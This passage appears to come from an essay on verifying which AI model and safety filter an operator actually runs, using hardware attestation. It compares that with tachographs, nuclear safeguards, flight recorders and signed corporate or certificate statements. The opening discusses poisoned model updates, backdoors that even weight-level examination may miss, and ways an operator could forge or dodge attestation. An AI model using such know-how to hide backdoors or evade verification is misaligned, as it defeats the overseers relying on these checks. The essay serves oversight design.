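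OpenAI's cloud-only rule would be easier to support with evidence. OpenAI could use a scheme like the Weight Custody Manifest to release the model's key only to listed servers. No usable copy of the model could then end up on a drone unless somebody broke the hardware's security. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a copy on board, but a weapon with a reliable network link could send its camera images to a data centre and act on the reply.

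Attestation might give better evidence of a model's refusal rate than a contract does. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) revealed that the military had wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI responded that the phrase was not in the signed contract, according to *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (Direct Message News, 2026). An attested test of the deployed model, like the audits that Schnabl and colleagues ran, could measure how often it refuses, regardless of the contract's wording.

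Attestation could confirm to the Department that the Claude in use was the one it had tested, and that the surrounding software gave Anthropic no means of access. This would have answered the fear that Anthropic might interfere during an operation. Anthropic had already given the court unrebutted evidence on that point, but it came from one of its own executives, and hardware evidence would have been more independent.

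A poisoned update is a harder problem because every new version has a new hash, which can't reveal a fault that Anthropic has trained into the model. The Department and its cloud providers test each version before use, but Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa proved that for some neural networks, even an examiner with all the weights can't reliably find a backdoor. Evidence about the training run might reduce the doubt if somebody can find a way to produce it across the thousands of machines that a large model needs.

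None of this would necessarily have persuaded the appeals court. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the vendor were reason enough for the label. An attestation quote could show the Department which version of Claude was running that day, but the Department was worried about what Anthropic might put in the next version.

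## Fields where a sealed device reports on a distrusted operator

Equipment for verifying a rival state's AI use is largely untested, but other fields have used comparable devices for decades. European lorries carry recorders that log drivers' hours, nuclear plants contain an international agency's seals and cameras, and airliners carry flight recorders. In each field, the party being monitored holds the device, as O holds its servers.

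### How a tachograph works

EU law normally limits a lorry driver to nine hours of driving a day, with a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) put staff costs at 30% to 40% of a haulier's operating costs, so a company whose drivers work illegal hours can undercut its competitors. The tachograph, a recorder in the cab, is meant to expose these violations.

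Specialist manufacturers build tachographs, and each model needs official approval and a security certificate before it goes on sale. The digital version works like this:

1. An approved workshop fits the recorder and a motion sensor on the gearbox. It pairs the two, so that the recorder accepts only that sensor's encrypted signal, then calibrates and seals them.
2. The driver inserts a personal smart card. The recorder logs driving automatically, and the driver enters other work by hand. The data go into the recorder's memory and onto the card.
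3. When somebody downloads the data, the recorder or card signs the file. The certificate for the signing key leads back to a European root authority, so an inspector can detect any later change to the file.
4. Inspectors examine the records at the roadside or at the haulier's offices.
5. A workshop inspects the equipment at least every two years.

The signature at step 3 has the same limit as the signature on a quote. If someone interferes with the sensor so that a moving lorry appears to be parked, the recorder will sign a false record and the signature will be valid.

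The smart tachograph, compulsory in new vehicles since June 2019, has a satellite receiver as a second source of evidence about movement. If the satellite data show the lorry moving while the motion sensor shows it standing still, the recorder logs a conflict. A second version, compulsory in new vehicles since August 2023, also records each border crossing, with the position, the time, the two countries and the odometer reading.

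People can fake satellite signals too, so this version is designed to check the digital signature on signals from Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. Galileo's signature service wasn't ready in time, according to the *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2023), prepared for the Commission by CORTE (an enforcement body), ETF (a union body), IRU (an industry body) and SQUARIS (a consultancy). The first units went on sale without the check and need a workshop visit to add it. Each border record has a flag showing whether the recorder had authenticated the position.

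A tachograph also keeps a history, so one inspection can cover many days, whereas a quote from one of O's servers covers only a single moment. In 2021 and 2022, EU inspectors stopped 3.56 million vehicles and checked 72.4 million working days at the roadside, or about 20 days per vehicle. Since the end of 2024, inspectors have been able to check the previous 56 days instead of 28.

### What inspectors find

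Nobody knows how many hauliers cheat. The rate that inspectors find depends heavily on which vehicles they stop and what they count. The European Transport Safety Council's *HGVs* (2016) cites German figures from checks aimed at tachograph records. Transport Operator's *‘Undetectable’ tacho cheating by foreign operators* (2017) covers general roadside checks in Britain, and ROADPOL's *Manipulating Tachographs On the Rise* (2021) covers one week of checks by Europe's traffic police. The European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024) has the most recent EU-wide figures.

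| Checks | Vehicles or checks | Cases of misuse or manipulation | Cases per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU roadside, 2007–2008 | 9 million | About 300,000 | 3.3 |
| Germany, targeted, 2015 | 22,000 | 5,533 with signs of manipulation | 25 |
| Britain, reported in 2017 | 223,000 | 440, in foreign vehicles only | 0.2 |
| ROADPOL, February 2021 | 329,429 | 796 | 0.24 |
| EU roadside, 2021–2022 | 3.56 million | About 92,000 | 2.6 |

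The last row is calculated from the Commission's figures, in which misuse and manipulation made up 6% of about 1.53 million roadside offences. The same calculation gives only about 1.3 cases per 100 vehicles for 2019 and 2020. Cheating may have doubled, but inspectors may also have become better at finding it or at choosing which lorries to stop.

Changes in inspection can move these numbers. At company premises, offences involving recording equipment rose from 26,926 to 192,810 between the same two periods. Dutch inspectors had shifted much of their work from the roadside to company offices, and over half of the offences they found there involved recording equipment, which may explain part of the rise. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) shows that Romania checked 21.3% of drivers' working days, the highest share in the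 EU. Romania found 0.18 offences of all kinds per 100 days, while Cyprus found 12.40. Differences in drivers' compliance are unlikely to account entirely for this roughly seventyfold gap, so a low rate of detected offences is poor evidence of honesty.

Inspectors also can't always prove the manipulation they suspect. The British agency suspected that about 400 more foreign lorries had manipulated equipment, but the fraud was too sophisticated to prove. Those lorries made up nearly half of the cases it had found or suspected.

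German law makes tachograph offences easier to prove. In BALM's *2025 Geschäftsbericht* (2025), the annual report of Germany's Federal Office for Logistics and Mobility, staff explain that a case usually starts with circumstantial evidence from the roadside, which they compare with the downloaded data. Merely having the means to manipulate a tachograph is an offence, although staff also try to establish who was responsible for installing it. Fines for manipulation go up to €30,000 per offence. A similar rule for AI could penalise O for opening a sealed server or failing to produce one, without proof that O had forged a quote.

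### Why tachographs still need people

Inspectors can now read some tachograph data by radio as a lorry drives past. Newer recorders transmit the lorry's registration number and up to 24 other items, such as whether the recorder has logged a motion conflict or a power cut in the past ten days. The trade news site trans.info (2025) reported 750,000 such checks in Germany in 2023, and BALM counted more than 1.25 million in 2024. BALM carried out 511,000 manual checks across both years.

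CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS describe the radio data as a way to choose which lorries to stop. An officer still has to confirm any suspicion at the roadside. EU law required every member state to equip its inspectors with readers for this data by August 2024, but trans.info found that some had not done so.

Manual inspections take a lot of people. In one week of May 2026, 494 officers inspected 556 vehicles in an operation run by the European Labour Authority. They found nothing wrong in 272 checks and issued €583,000 in fines (ELA, 2026). In 2021 and 2022, visits to company offices uncovered 3.81 offences per 100 working days checked, compared with 2.11 for roadside stops.

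These checks require skill, and the number of officers trained to analyse digital tachographs fell from 20,058 to 17,081 between the Commission's last two reporting periods. Newer rules require inspectors' training to cover how to detect manipulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024).

The recorder also depends on the workshop that calibrates it. If the workshop calibrates it dishonestly, every later record will be wrong but correctly signed. The 2011 impact assessment estimated that about 30% of workshops servicing the older paper-disc tachographs had been involved in fraud. Authorities tried to exclude those workshops when approving others for digital tachographs. Inspectors were especially worried about hauliers that owned workshops. An AI operator that supplies its own reference values creates the same problem.

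Ordinary audits rarely catch a dishonest workshop. Dutch inspectors had more success by turning up at random just after a calibration and asking the workshop to repeat it. The equivalent for O would be an inspector who arrives unannounced, picks a server and remeasures its software with the inspector's own tools.

Many frauds don't involve tampering with the recorder. Police and inspection bodies told the Commission that about 40% of tachograph fraud involved driver cards, such as when a driver borrowed a colleague's card or obtained a second one by reporting the first lost. A borrowed card is genuine but belongs to someone else, much as a diverted connection gives a client valid evidence from the wrong machine.

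The security of sealed equipment also becomes outdated. The impact assessment warned in 2011 that the first digital tachographs' encryption no longer met current certification standards and that the law had no way to keep up with progress in code-breaking. Hauliers working across borders had until the end of 2024 to replace those units. Despite these problems, the Commission reported that enforcement bodies widely agreed the digital tachograph was a great improvement on the paper disc, although the Commission lacked the fraud statistics to measure the improvement.

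### Seals and cameras in nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declaration with their own counts and measurements. Between visits, the agency's seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material.

The agency's traditional seal is a small metal capsule that closes over a wire, which an inspector threads through a container's fastening. Before issuing a seal, technicians in Vienna photograph the random scratches inside its cap. An inspector later cuts the seal off and sends it back to Vienna, where technicians compare the scratches with the photograph. A state can easily break the seal but would find it very hard to replace it with a convincing copy. Newer electronic seals send light through an optical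 fibre and record when anybody opens the loop.

The cameras sit in tamper-evident cases, and they sign and encrypt their pictures. Inspectors set the interval between pictures based on how long it would take to remove something. Moving a heavy container of spent fuel takes far longer than a few minutes, so pictures a few minutes apart should catch it. Inspectors would not have that much time with software, because O could replace model M and put it back many times a day.

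The IAEA owns most of this equipment, chooses the suppliers and arranges for outsiders to look for weaknesses. Its traditional inspection timetable depends on how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into a weapon: a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. Within that time, the agency aims to detect the loss of roughly enough material for one bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms.

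Seals can reveal a violation without preventing it. In December 2002, North Korea broke the IAEA's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear site, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The IAEA knew at once and said so publicly, but it couldn't stop North Korea from extracting the plutonium. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

It also matters who holds the recordings. From February 2021, Iran let some of the IAEA's cameras keep running but withheld the recordings. In June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. The agency then said it had lost track of Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and couldn't fully reconstruct what had happened. The cameras hadn't failed, but Iran held the recordings. O could similarly withhold its servers' logs unless the servers sent them directly to someone else.

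Before 1991, Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme, part of it at Tuwaitha, where inspectors regularly visited other buildings. Seals and cameras on the declared material could not reveal the programme. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it declare more of their activities and give inspectors wider access. Inspectors also take environmental samples, since traces of uranium or plutonium can reveal undeclared work. A hidden AI chip leaves no comparable residue, although it uses electricity.

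### The UK–Norway Initiative

Verifying the dismantlement of a nuclear warhead is harder because the inspector must not see how the warhead works. The United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began studying the problem together in 2007. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the UK may not help Norway acquire nuclear weapons and Norway may not seek such help, so both had reason to keep design secrets out of the measurements.

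Britain and Norway developed an information barrier, a box containing a radiation detector and simple electronics. The detector measures the sealed container that supposedly holds a nuclear warhead. The electronics compare the result with agreed criteria and switch on a green or red light, which is all the inspector sees. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the host and British staff playing the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the weapon material.

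The host must be certain that the box can't store or transmit the measurements. It wants to examine the box beforehand and keep it afterwards, because a box that has measured a warhead may still contain secrets. The inspector must be certain that nobody has altered the box to show green every time, but can't be sure of that once the host has had the box to itself. Sole custody makes either side more confident and the other less so.

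The partners' approach was to design the box jointly, keep it simple and let the inspector choose at random from several copies. Suppose that the host supplies ten boxes. The inspector chooses one for the measurement and takes four others home unused, to pull apart. The host does best by altering two boxes, and even then the chance that the inspector measures with an altered box and takes home only good ones is

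$$\frac{2}{10} \times \frac{5}{9} \approx 0.11$$

This protects only against changes made before the choice, so afterward both sides have to watch the chosen box or put their own seals on it. The exercises showed that inspectors could follow a supposed warhead through dismantlement without learning its secrets, but authenticating the equipment remained difficult. No treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm that an object is a warhead.

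AI verification has a similar conflict. O would want proof that an inspector's device couldn't copy model M or patients' records, and the inspector would want proof that O hadn't altered the device. An attestation result limited to pass or fail is like the green and red lights. But with ordinary attestation, O buys the servers and has sole custody of them after delivery, and nobody takes apart a random sample. A regulator could choose some of O's servers at random before they go into use and have a laboratory examine them.

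### Testing the flight-recorder analogy

Sokolov compares attestation to a flight recorder because independent parties make and read the recorder. Both points are broadly right. Specialist companies build recorders to standards set by aviation regulators. One recorder stores at least the last 25 hours of flight data, such as speed, altitude and control positions. Another records cockpit sound.

After an accident, the state where it happened normally leads the investigation, and the states where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built can send representatives. The purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators can compare the flight recordings with wreckage, radar and air traffic control tapes. After a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, the flight data showed an automatic system repeatedly pushing the nose down. That pointed to a fault in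 Boeing's design, so the evidence was useful against a manufacturer as well as an airline.

The analogy is weaker on custody. Airlines maintain their own recorders, check them regularly and often analyse the flight data themselves, although Sokolov says that only an independent investigator opens the recorder, after the event. Engineers design recorders to survive impact, fire and deep water, not to resist tampering by a dishonest owner. On SilkAir Flight 185, which crashed in Indonesia in 1997, both recorders stopped before the final dive. Indonesian investigators couldn't determine the cause, while American investigators thought the evidence pointed to a deliberate act by a pilot. If the Americans were right, the pilot responsible for the crash was also able to switch off the recorders.

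Airlines have little reason to tamper with flight recorders, because they don't want their aircraft to crash. A crash is also public and leads to an investigation. If O runs a cheaper model than it promised, it saves money and nothing visible prompts an investigation. The flight recorder is therefore a good guide to who should build and read the device, but it provides little evidence about whether a device can withstand an owner who profits from tampering with it. The tachograph is a better guide to that, because hauliers have an everyday financial reason to tamper with it.

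### What AI data centres lack

| | Tachograph | IAEA seals and cameras | Flight recorder | O's attested servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Approved manufacturers | Suppliers the IAEA chooses | Approved manufacturers | Chip makers |
| Who holds it | Haulier and driver | The inspected state | Airline | O |
| Who reads it | Police and transport inspectors | The IAEA | Accident investigators, and often the airline | A verifier, which O may run |
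| What it measures | Driving time, movement and, in newer units, position | Whether anyone opened or moved something | Flight data and cockpit sound | Software as it loads |
| Physical inspection | Workshop every two years, plus roadside checks | At intervals based on the material | Routine maintenance | None required by attestation |
| List of what should exist | Vehicle registers | The state's declaration, tested by inspectors | Aircraft registers | O's own list |
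| What the record shows | Better evidence than paper, but continuing fraud | Open violations detected, hidden sites missed | Causes of many accidents found, with gaps when recording stops | No publicly known case of a lie exposed |

O's servers already have some of the features that made these devices useful. An outside company makes the chips, the evidence is signed, and the relying party can insist on an independent verifier. The cryptography in a modern server is probably better than a tachograph's.

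The IAEA's equipment can be broken, but its designers, unlike the chip makers, assume that whoever holds it is the adversary and try to make any tampering visible. Inspectors don't put their own seals on ordinary servers or visit to check them.

Attestation also lacks a second measurement of the same fact. A cheating haulier has to make the motion sensor agree with the satellite data, the odometer, and any fuel receipts and delivery papers, but a stolen chip key may be enough to forge everything the verifier sees. The power meters and network taps proposed for treaties could provide a cross-check, but the methods are still immature.

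Police can check whether a lorry on the road should have a tachograph, but nobody outside O's buildings sees a server that O has left off its list. The Iraqi case suggests a regulator should put at least as much effort into finding undeclared machines as into checking declared ones.

The remaining gap is legal. A haulier must carry a working tachograph and show its records to an inspector, and can be fined for tampering even if nobody proves that a driver exceeded the limits. Attestation is usually something O chooses to offer. Using chips already on sale, a regulator could require it, seal O's servers, send inspectors without notice and treat a broken seal or a missing server as a violation. O could still steal a key, but only by opening a sealed server or buying an undeclared one, and an inspector could catch it doing either.

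## Fields where a named person or company signs

Tachographs, seals and flight recorders produce evidence about what happened. Other fields rely mainly on a statement signed by a named person or company. No device confirms the statement, so these fields give some idea of what O's signature would add without attestation.

| Field | What the signer states | Who signs | Penalty for a false statement | Who checks |
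|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company accounts | The report is accurate and fairly presents the company's finances | Chief executive and finance chief | Up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine | Outside auditors and the securities regulator |
| Aircraft parts | The part meets an approved design or has had approved maintenance | Authorised staff of an approved manufacturer or repair shop | Loss of approval, or prosecution for fraud | The buyer's inspectors, while regulators audit the signers |
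| Software sold to the US government | The producer follows a list of secure development practices | Chief executive or a designated employee | Up to five years in prison | Usually nobody, unless the producer hires an assessor |
| Website identity | This key belongs to whoever controls this domain name | A certificate authority | Removal from browsers' lists of trusted authorities | Annual auditors, browser makers and readers of public logs |

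### Chief executives and their accounts

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 27 June 2002 ordered the heads of 947 companies with revenues above $1.2 billion to certify their accounts, most of them by 14 August. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed that July, extended the duty to every listed company.

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to state in each annual and quarterly report that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material false statements, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. Section 906 requires a shorter statement and adds criminal penalties. According to FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, an officer who knowingly certifies a non-compliant report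 faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the officer does so "willfully".

Economists have tested whether investors believed companies more once their chiefs had signed. They compare a share's return on the day with the return its usual relationship to the market would predict:

$$\text{abnormal return} = r - (\alpha + \beta\, r_m)$$

Here $r$ is the share's return, $r_m$ is the market's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from earlier trading. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, applied this test to the 688 companies with the August deadline. They found no significant reaction to the companies that certified or to the few that didn't. Most of those few were already known to be in trouble. Haslem told Florida State University (2007) that "the market had already sorted out which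 were good or bad."

A relying party can't learn much from a signature that nearly everyone gives. Suppose 99% of honest companies sign and so do 95% of dishonest ones. A signature then multiplies the odds that a company is honest by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04.

Other researchers did find an effect. Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied the 42 bank holding companies under the same order. Their shares gained an average of 0.3% to 0.6% more than expected on the day they certified. The gain came mainly from banks that signed early and was related to features that make a bank hard for outsiders to assess, such as risky lending. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, also found positive returns on average, with higher returns for companies that were under investigation, recognised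 revenue aggressively or used Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor.

These results may be less contradictory than they look. If a signature reassures investors only about companies they already doubted, an average over hundreds of trusted companies could easily hide the effect. But share prices reflect investors' beliefs, which may have been wrong.

Studies of companies' accounts are a better test, and the American studies have mixed results. Lobo and Zhou (2006), in *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?*, found that companies reported more cautiously after certification began. Zhou (2008), in *Financial reporting after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, noted that cautious reporting can also be a form of manipulation and called the early findings inconclusive. According to *The Sarbanes-Oxley act and mitigation of earnings management*, the SEC's order reduced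 the inflation of earnings by one measure but not by another.

India provides a neater comparison, because a 2013 law required certification of annual accounts but not quarterly ones. Shette and Kuntluru (2025), in *Does CEO/CFO certification impact earnings quality?*, looked for rounding up in the profits of 4,128 companies. A manager who turns a profit of 19.8 million into 20.1 million changes the second digit from nine to zero. Benford's law, which describes how often digits appear in many kinds of natural data, gives the expected share of each second digit $d$:

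$$P(d) = \sum_{k=1}^{9} \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{10k + d}\right)$$

This comes to about 12.0% for zero and 8.5% for nine. Annual profits departed significantly from these shares in the two years before the law, but not in the two years after it. Quarterly profits showed no improvement. This is fairly good evidence that signing changed behaviour, though annual accounts also get a fuller audit than quarterly ones, so signing may not explain all of the improvement.

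Voluntary signatures may be more informative. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) reports that companies that chose to include a certification were less likely to inflate their earnings. This may be because honest companies were more willing to sign. If so, a signature would still help a relying party choose between operators, but it would help less once the law required everyone to sign.

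### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, was among the companies whose chiefs certified their accounts in August 2002, but its accounts were false. Its founder, Richard Scrushy, became the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted* puts the overstatement of earnings at $2.7 billion. PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges* reports that fifteen former executives pleaded guilty and five former finance chiefs testified against Scrushy. The jury acquitted him on every count in June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation.

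The signature proved that Scrushy had vouched for the accounts. Prosecutors also had to prove that he knew they were false, and he argued that his subordinates had deceived him. In 2009 a judge in a shareholders' civil suit, where the standard of proof is lower, held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

If O's chief executive signed a statement that filter F was on when it was off, a prosecutor would face the same difficulty. Hardware evidence could show whether the filter was on, but not what the chief executive knew. A regulator could avoid the problem by making the company liable for any false statement, whatever its managers knew. The 95% chance of proof in the earlier deterrence example assumes such a rule.

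### Forged papers for aircraft parts

An airline can't tell by looking at a bolt who made it or how long it has been in service, so it relies on the paperwork. An authorised release certificate (Form 1 in Europe, Form 8130-3 in the United States) identifies a part and gives its quantity and condition. An authorised employee of an approved manufacturer or repair shop signs the certificate. Traders who buy and resell parts pass the certificates on.

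Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala ran AOG Technics, a British trader, from his home in Surrey. Between January 2019 and July 2023 the company sold over 60,000 engine parts with forged certificates, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*. Most were for the CFM56, the world's most widely used commercial aircraft engine. Zamora altered genuine certificates on his computer and made false shipping records to suggest he had bought the parts directly from manufacturers such as Safran. He also invented sales and quality managers, whose names appeared on emails and documents. Aviation Week's *UK Serious Fraud Office Secures Conviction In AOG Technics Case* reports that thousands of the parts were second-hand.

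The AOG Technics fraud ended because an airline asked Safran whether a certificate was real. Safran said it was fake and alerted the authorities. British and European regulators issued safety notices on 4 August 2023 and the American regulator followed on 21 September, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *AOG Technics Ltd* (2024). Airlines had to ground aircraft.

The parts with forged certificates sold for £6.9 million, or about £115 each. At that price, buyers probably saw little reason to contact the manufacturer about every delivery. Airlines and manufacturers lost an estimated £39.3 million or more, nearly six times what the parts sold for.

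Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025. On 23 February 2026 a court sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison, out of a maximum of ten years. Proceedings to recover the money continue.

Digital signatures would probably have stopped this version of the fraud. If Safran had signed each certificate with its own key, Zamora couldn't have altered one undetected, and buyers could have verified certificates by computer instead of contacting Safran as the airline did. Regulators already allow electronic signatures on release certificates. But the protection works only if buyers reject paper copies and scans, because otherwise a forger can send those.

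A digital signature also wouldn't link the certificate to particular bolts. Zamora could have bought a hundred genuine bolts and sent copies of their certificate with a thousand old ones. Small parts often have only a batch number, so the buyer would see a valid signature and a matching number. To catch this, the industry would need a shared record of how many parts each certificate covers and who holds them now. A quote from a real chip leaves a similar gap if it has no information about the building around the chip.

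Zamora was an impostor who used other companies' names. Signatures work well against impostors. O's signature would stop a rival from issuing statements in O's name, but O could still sign a false statement.

### The US government's software form

Software producers who signed the US government's form vouched for their own conduct, so their position is closer to O's. In 2020 the government discovered that intruders had hidden malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds. A presidential order of May 2021 called for better security in the software that agencies buy. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to use covered software only if its producer had attested to developing it securely. The final form appeared in March 2024.

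The form in *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, has the signer attest that, "to the best of my knowledge", the software producer consistently follows certain practices. These include protecting the systems that build the software, requiring more than a password to access them, tracking where components came from and checking for vulnerabilities. The attestation also covers future versions until the producer tells agencies that its practices have changed.

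The chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company had to sign CISA's self-attestation form. An earlier draft had required the signature of the chief executive or chief operating officer, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*. If a producer submitted an approved outside assessment instead, nobody at the company needed to sign. A producer that couldn't attest to every practice could explain the gaps and submit a plan to fix them.

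The general requirement ended on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), OMB director Vought told agencies that the requirement had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also objected that it ignored insecure hardware and kept agencies from setting requirements to suit their own risks. Agencies may still use the form. The administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

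Lipner, in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, disputed the charge that the form was burdensome, replying for the industry group SAFECode that its members hadn't found it especially so. The group's main concern was that the form covered only some of the recommended practices. CISA estimated that completing the form took 3 hours and 20 minutes, though that excludes any work needed to make the statement true. The charge that the form was unproven is harder to answer, because it had been final for less than two years and neither Vought nor Lipner cited any measurement of whether it had made software safer.

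### False statements about cybersecurity

Liability for false statements continued after the general requirement ended. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a manager who avoids finding out can still be liable. These cases are civil, so they are also easier to prove than the criminal case against Scrushy.

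The Act also pays people to report false claims. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and typically keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 such suits in the year to September 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Most of the money recovered that year came from health care, but the department is increasingly interested in cybersecurity cases.

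Several of these involve a score, from −203 to 110, that defence contractors report for their own security. In January 2021 MORSECORP reported 104. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that the true figure was −142, but it didn't correct its score until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. The company admitted these facts and agreed to pay $4.6 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The whistleblower received $851,000.

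LOGZONE, a Navy contractor, gave itself a perfect score of 110, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Government assessors gave it −170, which is 280 points lower on a scale that spans 313 points. The case was settled without a finding of liability, as the Department of Justice announced in June 2026 in *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*.

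Product claims can lead to the same kind of case. The gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had falsely claimed its software met security standards. The whistleblower, a former director at the company, received $1.9 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*.

In each of these three cases, somebody with access to the company's systems or records discovered the false statement by comparing it with the facts. The government could then hold the company to a definite, recorded statement. Nobody knows how many false scores remain undiscovered.

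The process can also be slow. In 2025 Raytheon and Nightwing Group, which had bought one of Raytheon's businesses, agreed to pay $8.4 million over alleged conduct between 2015 and 2021, according to the Department of Justice's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*.

The payments are modest for large companies. Wulf, Belk and Tarosky (2026) report in *Honeywell settlement shows FCA risk for NIST 800-171 gap* that Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 in a settlement announced on 1 September 2026. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) counts $972,628 of that as restitution, so the total is 2.1 times the restitution. If restitution roughly equals the company's gain, a payment of that size deters only companies that think they have at least a 48% chance of paying it. Legal costs and the risk of losing contracts would lower that threshold.

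The operator would face similar legal risk if it sold AI services to the US government and falsely stated that it ran a particular model with a particular filter on. An employee who knew the truth could earn a large reward for reporting it. A hospital or a foreign government would have to write comparable penalties and rewards into its own contracts or laws.

### How websites prove their identity

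A browser that connects to a bank has to check that the key it receives belongs to the bank. A certificate authority checks that an applicant controls a domain name, then signs a certificate tying that name to the applicant's key. Browsers come with a list of authorities they trust. Nearly any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any domain, so a single bad authority endangers every website.

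In 2011 an intruder broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to intercept Iranian users' traffic. DigiNotar had discovered the break-in weeks earlier but hadn't told the public. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys Google's sites should use, so it warned a user in Iran, who reported the problem. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and it was bankrupt within a month.

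DigiNotar had passed its audits and had formidable physical security. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, written by someone who consulted for the company in the 1990s, includes a recollection of a data centre surrounded by anti-tank barriers from the Second World War.

Google engineers responded to such cases by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that works like this:

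1. The authority sends the certificate it is about to issue to several logs, which different organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours.
3. The authority includes the timestamps in the finished certificate.
4. The browser rejects a certificate that doesn't have enough of them. Chrome has applied this rule to all new certificates since 2018.
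5. Website owners, or companies they hire, search the logs for certificates in their names.

The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, and signs that hash. Proving that a certificate is among $n$ entries takes about $\log_2 n$ hashes, which for a billion certificates is 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. A similar proof shows that the log has only added entries since an earlier date. Apple's log of server software relies on the same idea.

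In September 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. A subsidiary of Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it as a test. Symantec first reported 23 test certificates. Google found more after a few minutes of searching, and Symantec then reported another 164, along with 2,458 for unregistered domains. An outside researcher found further bad certificates in the logs in 2017. Google decided to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates, and Symantec sold the business. Chrome didn't finish removing trust in the certificates until October 2018 because so many websites depended on them.

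Browser makers can remove a certificate authority without proving in court that anybody meant to deceive. They removed the Chinese authority WoSign after finding in 2016 that it had backdated certificates to avoid a ban on an outdated hash function. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, which had repeatedly broken the rules and its promises to improve. An authority that loses browsers' trust can hardly sell certificates, so the penalty is far heavier than most of the False Claims Act settlements.

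The logs work only if somebody reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to Cloudflare. Cloudflare runs one of the best-known logs and a log-monitoring service, yet it didn't notice the certificates until outsiders pointed them out in September 2025.

A similar log of O's signed statements would keep those statements consistent, but it would be much worse at exposing false ones. Google could recognise the false certificate because it knew what it had requested. Somebody who read O's statement about M in a log would have no such knowledge, so they couldn't tell whether it was true.

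### Whether attested software could replace part of the audit

Certificate authorities undergo an annual audit. Unmitigated Risk objects that the auditors are usually accountants rather than security specialists, and that they examine a small sample of evidence supplied by the company that pays them. The authority's systems may also change thousands of times between audits. Unmitigated Risk first explored attested software as an answer in 2022. The newer essay describes a design in more detail:

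1. One attested program checks the applicant's identity and the authority's rules, then signs an authorisation.
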